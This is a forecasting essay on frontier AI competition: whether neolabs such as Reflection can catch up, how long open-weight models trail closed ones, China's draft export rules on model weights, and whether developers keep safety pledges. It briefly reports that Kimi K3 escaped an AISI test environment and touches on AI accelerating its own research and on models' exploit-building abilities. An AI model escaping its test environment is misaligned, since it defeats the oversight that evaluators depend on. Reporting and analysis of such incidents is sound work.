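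A model built on another developer's weights is weak evidence of what its maker could train from scratch. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train it. If Rakuten trained it on another trillion tokens, that added about 7%. A company that can afford the extra training may be far from able to afford the original run, and its next model depends on what DeepSeek or another developer chooses to publish.

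This approach can still produce very good models. Thomson Reuters argues in a technical report that a wide range of institutions can reach frontier performance by continuing to train open-weight models. The hedge fund Bridgewater said its custom version of Alibaba's Qwen beat the top proprietary models at lower cost, according to Business Standard's *Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines launches an open-weight AI model* (2026). Both organisations are describing their own work, and Bridgewater's claim is about its own uses, not general capability.

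In a count of developers, a model adapted from another organisation's model belongs to whoever trained the original. South Korea's science ministry took a similar view in January 2026, when it dropped Naver Cloud from its national programme partly because a component of Naver's model used weights from Qwen. For rules about how people use AI, the adapted model counts as a separate model, because the company that adapts it, such as Rakuten, decides what its version will refuse to do.

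### What makes entry easier

Newcomers can build on what others have learned. Open-weight developers often publish their architectures and training methods in detail, and researchers who leave large labs take years of experience with them.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, saves more work. Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch but used open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate some of its early post-training data (examples that teach a model that already predicts text to follow instructions and use tools). The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'* adds that the company plans to produce all of this data itself for its next model. Distillation works well for catching up with a stronger model but helps much less with overtaking it, because the stronger model's outputs mainly contain what it could already do.

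Better algorithms could help a small lab more, if it discovers them first. Flapping Airplanes, a neolab that wants to train models with less data and compute, raised $1 billion without a product, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. Once such methods are public, they also reduce the compute needed to match older models. If that compute fell by two thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^25 in two years. Many companies could then match today's best models, but the leaders would have better ones.

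### AI research inside the leading labs

The leading labs may also be getting faster, which would make them harder to catch. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in autumn 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

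Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with it as without AI. That number comes from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves much less weight than the benchmark scores. METR's overall estimate, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is also about twofold, with a wider interval of about 1.3 to 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

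A doubling can matter a lot to a newcomer. Suppose a new lab is 20 ECI points behind the leaders and improves by 30 points a year, while the leaders have recently improved by 14 points a year.

| Leaders' gain per year | Newcomer's gain per year | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 30 points | 15 months |
| 27 points (1.9 times as fast) | 30 points | About 6 years |
| 27 points | 45 points | 13 months |

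In the last row the newcomer also speeds up, by half, because it uses AI for its own research. The height of the barrier therefore depends on how much of this benefit outsiders can get. They can buy access to public models, but Anthropic has not released the internal models behind its own acceleration. It also redacted METR's account of what drives the speed-up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing the details could give others a roadmap for going faster.

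FutureSearch takes this argument furthest, saying that investors in neolabs are in effect betting against self-improving AI. It expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any neolab has something serious. Yet Moonshot and Alibaba both entered the ECI's top five between the end of 2025 and August 2026, while Anthropic was already accelerating. The ECI covers only public models, so both companies may still have fallen further behind the best internal ones. METR's figures also come from only one company. They justify lowering a newcomer's chances, but not ruling it out.

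### A worked estimate for Reflection

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind and founded Reflection in early 2024. It has raised about $4.7 billion and released Beam on 16 October 2026. The question is whether Reflection, as an independent company, will be among the ECI's top five developers at any time before the end of 2028.

Reflection is more like the six well-funded neolabs than the full group of 29. By December 2026, those six had existed for a combined total of about nine years, and none had succeeded. With nine years, the formula used above is k/(10 + k), which gives 2/12, or 17%, over two years. That is 1 to 5 in odds, which are easier to update.

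Beam is a weak start. It scored 44.4 on the coding test DeepSWE, against 74.2 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). In October it scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, where the best open-weight model had 46 and the fifth-best model overall had 54, according to FutureSearch. (A later listing gives Beam 18, probably because the scale changed, as it did when an earlier rescaling took Inkling from 41 to about 25.) But xAI and DeepSeek also began with unremarkable models, and Beam's scores were still rising when its training ended. If a first model this weak is twice as likely from a lab that will fail as from one that will succeed, the odds of success halve, to 1 to 10.

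The acceleration inside the leading labs justifies lowering the odds further. The base rate already reflects part of this effect, since neolabs were failing to break through while the acceleration was happening, so a reduction of a quarter seems enough. That gives odds of 0.075 to 1, or a probability of 7%.

Reflection might also not stay independent. The Financial Times reported in October that Nvidia was in talks to invest more or buy it, though Turing Post notes that the talks had not produced a completed deal. Reflection also has a financial reason to sell. It pays SpaceXAI $150 million a month for GB300 chips, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), and at that rate the $4.7 billion would last about two and a half years if Reflection spent it on nothing else. FutureSearch's median forecast for its annualised revenue at the end of 2027 is only $60 million.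 A 25% chance of a sale or collapse before Reflection could enter lowers the estimate to about 5%.

The number of chips Reflection could rent does not rule out its reaching the frontier. At $2.74 per H100 per hour, $150 million a month would rent about 75,000 H100s, enough for 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is about a twentieth of the estimated largest run at the end of 2026, so Reflection would have to compete with much less compute, as Moonshot did.

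The 5% depends heavily on the assumptions. Starting from all 29 neolabs would give about 2%, while ignoring both Beam's score and the acceleration would give nearly 13%. FutureSearch is more optimistic, giving Reflection a 10% chance of a frontier model by June 2028 and 25% by September 2029, which implies about 16% by the end of 2028. It uses a somewhat different definition, which requires a top-five model rather than a top-five developer but accepts any recognised index. Its record on Reflection is short. In August it gave late January 2027 as the median date for the company's flagship model, and Beam arrived at the early edge of its 80% interval. Averaging the two forecasts in odds gives about 9%, or odds of 1 to 10, which is reasonable to use for now.

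Reflection is already training Beam's successor, and a larger model may arrive in early 2027. If that model matches the best open-weight model at the time, and a lab that will reach the frontier is five times as likely to do this as one that will fail, the odds rise to 1 to 2, a 33% chance. If Nvidia buys Reflection first, the answer is no, and the forecaster should raise the estimate for Nvidia instead.

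## Forecasting open-weight releases and how far they trail

Most of the challengers publish their models' weights, unlike most of the leaders. To predict when anyone will be able to download a model with a dangerous capability, a regulator therefore needs to forecast how long open-weight models will take to match a given closed model and which developers will still be publishing weights by then.

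### Measuring the lag

On a plot of the best closed and best open-weight scores over time, the capability lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, and the gap in points is the vertical distance. For example, OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 matched some of its benchmark scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of just over four months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, based on ECI scores, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch's headline figure is three months. The method counts a statistical tie as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, counts as having matched GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. The lag varied a lot, and it briefly disappeared in summer 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best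 closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI changed how it measures the open-weight lag in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the best model on the earlier date, the average rose to six months.

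*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which reports tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking ability, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag only in hacking. It reports results on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks. AISI's internal tests in 2025 had found lags of six to ten months.

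More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined many hacking benchmarks into one index and placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture.

The longest lags come from private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders cannot see. The lag here is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model passing a given score, measured at a series of scores on each benchmark. It is eight to ten months on eight private benchmarks and four to six months on nine public ones.

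| Measurement | Date | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | 3 months | Average since 2023, ties count as matches |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months | Average for January to May 2026, ties count |
| Epoch AI, strictly higher score | May 2026 | 6 months | The same days and models |
| CAISI, overall | July 2026 | 6 months | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 |
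| CAISI, cyber | July 2026 | 4 months | GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| AISI, cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 months | GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 |
| Barry, cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months | GLM-5.3 with the earlier closed frontier |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months | First model past each score |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months | First model past each score |

### Why the estimates differ

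CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 depend heavily on the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a non-public test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it scored significantly below even Opus 4.6.

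Open-weight models' extra lag on private benchmarks may arise because their developers tune them to public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. The measured gap is also small on any benchmark where both models being compared score near the maximum. Some of the extra lag may come from hosting problems, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host lowers the score. Hosting problems don't explain the PortBench result, since CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores.

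In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring several years of models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects what people wanted to test when they made it. An apparent change in the lag since 2023 could therefore be partly due to changes in the tests.

The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. It is shortest on the day of a strong open-weight release and then grows by one day every day until the next one. If nobody had released a better open-weight model, GLM-5.2 would have gone from four months behind in mid-June to six months behind in mid-August. AISI and CAISI compare release dates, so they measure the lag near its minimum. Epoch's daily average includes the growth between releases.

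Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the frontier range from zero to seven months. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On that test, it had no lag. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits end to end without help. They conclude that GLM-5.3 also has strong capabilities of this kind, which implies a lag of about four months, from that announcement to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August.

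Anthropic employees wrote the paper, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the paper's conclusion does not conflict with Barry's. A model can become able to do something while still scoring below the first model that could do it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. For a regulator worried about that ability, the date it arrives matters more than the average gap on an index.

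### Why followers keep catching up without overtaking

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how a capability can spread quickly while the same companies stay ahead. Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of training a model to any given level. More developers can then afford that level, which the paper calls the access effect. But the leaders benefit from the same improvements and can use their larger budgets to train more capable models, which it calls the performance effect.

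If better algorithms make each operation three times as useful every year, a follower training with 10^25 FLOP can, after two years, nearly match what a leader achieved with 10^26 FLOP at the start. But if the leader uses the same improved algorithms and still trains with 10^26 FLOP, it keeps its tenfold advantage in effective compute.

Real followers have caught up much faster than this. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on the ECI than xAI's Grok 4, which was less than seven months older. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used 86 times less compute. A threefold annual improvement explains a factor of only 1.8 over that period. The remaining factor of 47 must come from elsewhere, such as better data, methods that other labs had published, distillation, or an error in the speculative estimate for Grok 4.

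Running costs fall as well. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that both could solve every time. At advertised prices, each task cost $0.28 with DeepSeek's model and $12.50 with Anthropic's. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. A controlled release therefore gives defenders time to use the best closed models first, but the access effect limits how long that advantage lasts.

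### When will open weights match GPT-6.2 Astra?

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The question is when an open-weight model will first match or exceed its ECI score.

Epoch's May estimate put the gap at 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, open-weight models need about seven months to gain 8 points, and the interval implies six to nine months.

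Kimi K2.5 passed OpenAI's o3 more than nine months after o3's release, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 more than eight months after GPT-5's. Both lags are longer than Epoch's six-month average because they are counted from the earlier model's release, while Epoch counts from the last day on which a model was the best. The median model stays the best for about seven weeks, so the choice of starting date makes a substantial difference.

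Eight months is a reasonable median, which gives mid-July 2027. An 80% interval of 5 to 12 months seems about right, or mid-April to mid-November 2027. A match in under five months would require an unusually fast follower or a disappointing year for OpenAI. The interval extends to 12 months because GPT-6.2 Astra may be further above the trend than earlier models were. AISI similarly warns that the cyber lag it measured in the summer may not hold for the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

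Under Epoch's looser rule, the median would be about two months earlier. For performance on private tests, it would probably be later. The estimate assumes that at least one developer near the frontier keeps publishing its best weights, which depends on a few companies and one government.

### Why developers publish or withhold

A developer without an established product can win users by publishing its model's weights. Anyone can then test the model, run it privately and build on it. Customers who have the weights don't have to trust the developer to stay in business or keep the model unchanged. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies gained trust, worldwide adoption and brand recognition this way, but gave up revenue.

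Some companies earn their money from products or services that sell better when models are free. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that wider use of open models increases demand for Nvidia's chips. Amazon can sell customers the computing they need to run Ergo. Thinking Machines sells tools for customising models, so it benefits when good open models are available.

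The main reason to withhold weights is that a developer can charge more for a model that nobody else can host. Withholding also makes it harder for rivals to copy the design. Safety and government pressure are other reasons. Outsiders often cannot tell which reason was decisive, because a company can cite safety when it also stands to gain revenue.

One hypothesis is that developers publish model weights while they are behind and stop when they have something valuable to protect. The table covers seven decisions that test this and lists how many ECI points each model was behind the best public model of its time. The Llama scores come from Epoch's October 2025 data and the others from its May 2026 data. The figure for gpt-oss-120b compares it with GPT-5, which came out two days later.

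| Model | Date | Points behind | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 2 | Published |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | At least 7 | Published |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 9 | Published |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 5 | Withheld |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 7 | Published |
| Meta's Muse Spark | April 2026 | 3 | Withheld |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 6 | Published |

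Six of the seven cases fit the pattern. Developers released the weights of models that were at least six points behind and withheld two that were closer. Seven hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, though, and Llama 3.1-405B is a serious exception, because Meta released its weights when it was nearly the best model in the world.

Meta's business explains that decision better than its position does. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta lost little by giving its models away because it did not sell access to them, and that open models protected it from depending on a rival's platform. By April 2026, Meta was offering Muse Spark, a strong model it could charge for, through an API, and it had stopped publishing its best weights.

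OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows why the wording of a release forecast matters. In August 2025, OpenAI published it as an open-weight model but kept GPT-5, its best model, closed. A forecast that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model was therefore correct, but a forecast that it would publish its best one was not. gpt-oss-120b was also not the best open-weight model at its release, since a Qwen model from July scored five points higher on the ECI. For a company like OpenAI, publishing a weaker model can win goodwill and developers with little harm to its main product.

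Alibaba has been the least consistent. Epoch's data list Qwen2.5-Max, from January 2025, and Qwen3-Max as available only through an API, although Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* describes Alibaba's decision to withhold a flagship in spring 2026 as the first of its kind. The exception was Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba promised in August 2026. It then withheld those of Qwen4-Max Preview in November. That makes one open model out of five in the Max series, counting the one from spring 2026, so the rule of succession gives the next one a 2/7, or 29%, chance of being open. A forecast based on Alibaba's reputation for open weights, which it earned with smaller models, would have been much higher.

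Reflection's Beam and Thinking Machines' Inkling also fit the hypothesis but barely test it, because both models were well behind the leaders and neither company had a large API business to protect. Reflection would also find it harder than most companies to stop releasing weights, because it has presented itself to investors and customers as the American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. We don't yet know what either company would do with a model that could compete with OpenAI's best.

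The best starting assumption for most developers is that they will publish or withhold the weights of their next flagship as they did with the last one. At least three of the 19 developers in the December 2026 list changed their policy during the year: Meta and Alibaba, which both withheld flagships after publishing earlier ones, and Amazon, which went from closed to open. That gives a starting estimate of about a one-in-six chance per year that a developer changes its policy. The forecaster should raise this estimate for a developer that is close to the frontier, has begun to earn serious API revenue, or faces a new government rule.

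### China's draft export rules

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so a single decision by the Chinese government could change the forecast for many of them. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates the first closed-door talks on possible limits to June 2026. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. In July, Reuters reported that the participants had discussed limiting the most advanced models, both open and closed, and that any limits might apply only to future models. According to Gradient Flow, the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable models inside China.

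On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large language model, including its weights, if the model meets any of three conditions. ChinaTalk explains what each condition would cover.

| Condition | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
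|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute | None, since the largest estimates were about 2 × 10^25 |
| At least two trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max |
| World top ten in performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or another measure | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking |

The parameter count is the condition that matters most for now. Chinese developers are short of compute, so they build very large models that use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Moonshot would have to train Kimi K3.1 Pro on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, but the model's 2.8 trillion parameters exceed the two-trillion limit regardless of training compute. A developer could avoid this condition by building a slightly smaller model, but The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that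 Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The draft would not necessarily stop open releases. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a ministry spokesperson saying that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that open-source exports would receive automatic licences on registration. Shivam cites the analyst Alex Colville, who says it is unclear how this would work in practice and that new compliance duties could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies.

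The draft would require an export licence for publishing a model's weights, but not for letting foreign customers keep using the model through an API. This makes withholding weights slightly more attractive. However, weights that a company publishes before the rules take effect would be exempt, which is a reason to publish early. A burst of Chinese releases over the winter would therefore be weak evidence that releases will continue.

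The draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The consultation closed on 15 November, and a day later Bloomberg reported that developers were already adapting. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the offensive cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing such abilities may let developers keep publishing weights. Alibaba released its latest flagship without weights.

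It is harder to say what caused each decision. Alibaba had withheld flagship models long before the draft, and American companies had also restricted their most capable hacking models. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) describes several incidents that preceded the changes. In one, Kimi K3 escaped from an AISI test environment. In another, hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving offensive material out of training was a cost-effective but imperfect way to remove hacking abilities.

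The catalogue still appeared to be a draft on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described it as a proposal. But one part, which requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies, has been in force since 16 October. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says it is still unsettled which activities this requirement covers. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing weights.

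Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as showing that Beijing could shut off open models, not that it has decided to. The automatic licences support that reading, but they also mean the ministry could tighten the rules later without writing new ones, by making the licences less automatic.

These rules matter for the GPT-6.2 Astra forecast because the open-weight frontier currently depends heavily on Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro is well ahead of the next open-weight model. The draft and Moonshot's position near the frontier could justify raising the chance that the company withholds its best weights during 2027 from one in six to 30%. If another developer has a one-third chance of filling the gap, the chance that nobody near the frontier publishes weights is 0.30 × 2/3, or 20%.

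In that case the match would have to come from a developer that is further behind, perhaps 18 months after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, with an 80% interval of 11 to 30 months. Treating each case as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and weighting the two at 80% and 20%, moves the median from mid-July to mid-August 2027 and gives an 80% interval from about the end of April 2027 to about the start of June 2028. Uncertainty about what Beijing or Moonshot will do, and so about who will publish, adds six months to the late end of the forecast but barely changes the early end, so a regulator preparing for open weights to arrive should plan around the early end.

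### Signs that a developer is about to change

Executives sometimes signal a change before their company makes it. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source. Eight months later, Meta released Muse Spark without weights. Such a statement does not guarantee a change, but it loses a company some goodwill among developers, so executives probably do not make it casually.

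The delay between offering a model through an API and publishing its weights is easier to measure. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before publishing it, and Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3's weights on a set date after launch. A delay of a few weeks can be for testing. A company is more likely to withhold weights if the delay grows with every release, or if it launches a "preview" with no date for the weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max.

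A developer that intends to charge for its best model often keeps publishing smaller ones, so downloads and the number of releases can stay high after it stops releasing its best model's weights. Forecasters should therefore track the best model separately. Licences can also show whether a developer is becoming more or less open. Epoch's data list Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking with restrictions on use, but K2.5 and K2.6 without them, so Moonshot was becoming more open as its models improved.

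Investors can also push a company towards closed models. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, went public in January 2026 and was worth about $65 billion by July. Shareholders who paid that price will expect far more revenue, and one way to raise it is to charge for exclusive access. Z.ai has restricted open access before. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), it launched GLM-4 in January 2024, and the open-weight version that followed in June was only the small GLM-4-9B.

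In China, the wording of the final catalogue will be the most important sign, especially whether the automatic licences cover publishing weights to the general public. Transpacifica suggests watching for closed-only models from labs that used to publish their best models, and for government-required limits in open-weight models. Such limits would suggest that Beijing prefers to shape open releases rather than stop them.

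A forecaster can use these signs to update a probability. Suppose Moonshot has a 70% chance of publishing the weights of its next flagship, or odds of 7 to 3. It then launches the model as a preview with no date for the weights. If a company that will withhold the weights is three times as likely to do this as one that will publish them, the odds fall to 7 to 9, a 44% chance.

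## Predicting a developer's conduct from its promises and record

A regulator who knows which companies will reach the frontier still has to judge whether they will test their models, guard the weights, report problems and slow down when necessary. The companies' promises are the obvious evidence. Several groups have compared such promises with what companies later did or published, and companies have kept some kinds of promise much more often than others.

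### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), protect unreleased weights, and report publicly on their models' abilities and risks. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

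Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

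The results varied even more between promises than between companies.

| Promise | Companies that documented it |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 of 16 |
| Red-team every risk area in the commitments | 2 of 16 |
| Share safety information with government | 2 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Security costs money and customers rarely see it, whereas describing what a model can do also advertises it. Companies also have a good reason to keep some security measures secret, since the details could help an attacker. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have published more.

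These scores measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own publications, so a company scored zero whether it had broken a promise or kept it without telling anyone. Some high scores also mean little. The average score for labelling AI-made audio and images was 92%, but half the companies make no audio or image models and so satisfied the promise automatically.

The scores also can't show that the pledges changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies before they signed, or similar companies that never signed. OpenAI might have published the same documents without signing.

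Early signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September 2023. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. These are nearly the same finding, because the seven early signatories were the Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, but this is weak evidence that signing early predicts little by itself, because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff by then.

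### Ratings since then

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frontier safety policies, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Twenty companies eventually signed, and 12 of them had published a policy by December 2025. All six Forum members had done so, but only six of the other 14 signatories had.

The research organisation SaferAI scored those 12 policies on 65 criteria that it adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

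The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct more broadly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table compares the three sets of scores, with dashes for companies that the researchers did not rate.

| Developer | Wang and colleagues, 2024 evidence | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Answered the Institute's survey |
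|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – | – |
| G42 (UAE) | – | 24% | – | – |
| Magic (US start-up) | – | 11% | – | – |
| Naver (South Korea) | – | 10% | – | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F | No |
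| Z.ai | – | – | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | – | – | F | No |
| Mistral | – | – | F | No |

Eight companies have scores from both Wang and Stelling. The rank correlation is 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. A company's disclosures up to 2024 were therefore a good guide to the quality of its written policy a year later. The two measures overlap, though, because some of the policies already existed in 2024 and companies that publish a lot score higher on both. G42's relatively high score needs a caveat because SaferAI helped write the company's policy.

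Grades have been fairly stable over short periods. Of the eight companies graded in both the 2026 index and the previous edition seven months earlier, three kept their grades, three moved by one step (for example, from C+ to C), and xAI and DeepSeek each fell two steps, from D to F. A forecast that a company's grade next year will be about the same as this year's is hard to beat.

The five companies that answered the Institute's survey are also the top five in its ranking. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or answering may earn credit for practices that outsiders could not otherwise see. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the method doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

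None of the three Chinese developers has published a safety policy, and the Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. The previous edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) explains that binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting give Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators.

Researchers can also evaluate the models instead of the companies. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in a December 2026 tracker comparing how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Such tests don't depend on what companies disclose, so they can cover a newcomer on the day it releases a model.

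### Written policies against events

xAI, now SpaceXAI, published a draft safety policy in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. In July it released Grok 4 without a model card (a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results), although the company had committed to sharing evaluation results. The final policy appeared in August, about three months late. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had removed the draft's specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4 had already exceeded the ones for hacking.

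Companies with better ratings also sometimes publish documentation late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. A forecaster who asks whether a company will publish test results should therefore specify a date.

Whether a developer signs a code has been a poor guide to its ratings. In summer 2025, Mistral signed all of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A year later the Future of Life Institute ranked Meta fourth, xAI seventh and Mistral last. Signing does have legal consequences, however, because signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a safety policy that meets set criteria.

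Companies have had the most trouble keeping promises that would cost them business. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. All four have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable alternative.

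There are exceptions. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. An outsider could have predicted the refusal from the company's stated limits because they were narrow enough to apply to a specific demand.

Most safety policies are too vague to support that kind of forecast. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. OpenAI came closer with one of its thresholds for self-improving AI, set at a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

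Some policies also depend on what rivals do. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A forecaster predicting whether OpenAI will keep a safeguard therefore has to predict what the least careful frontier company will release.

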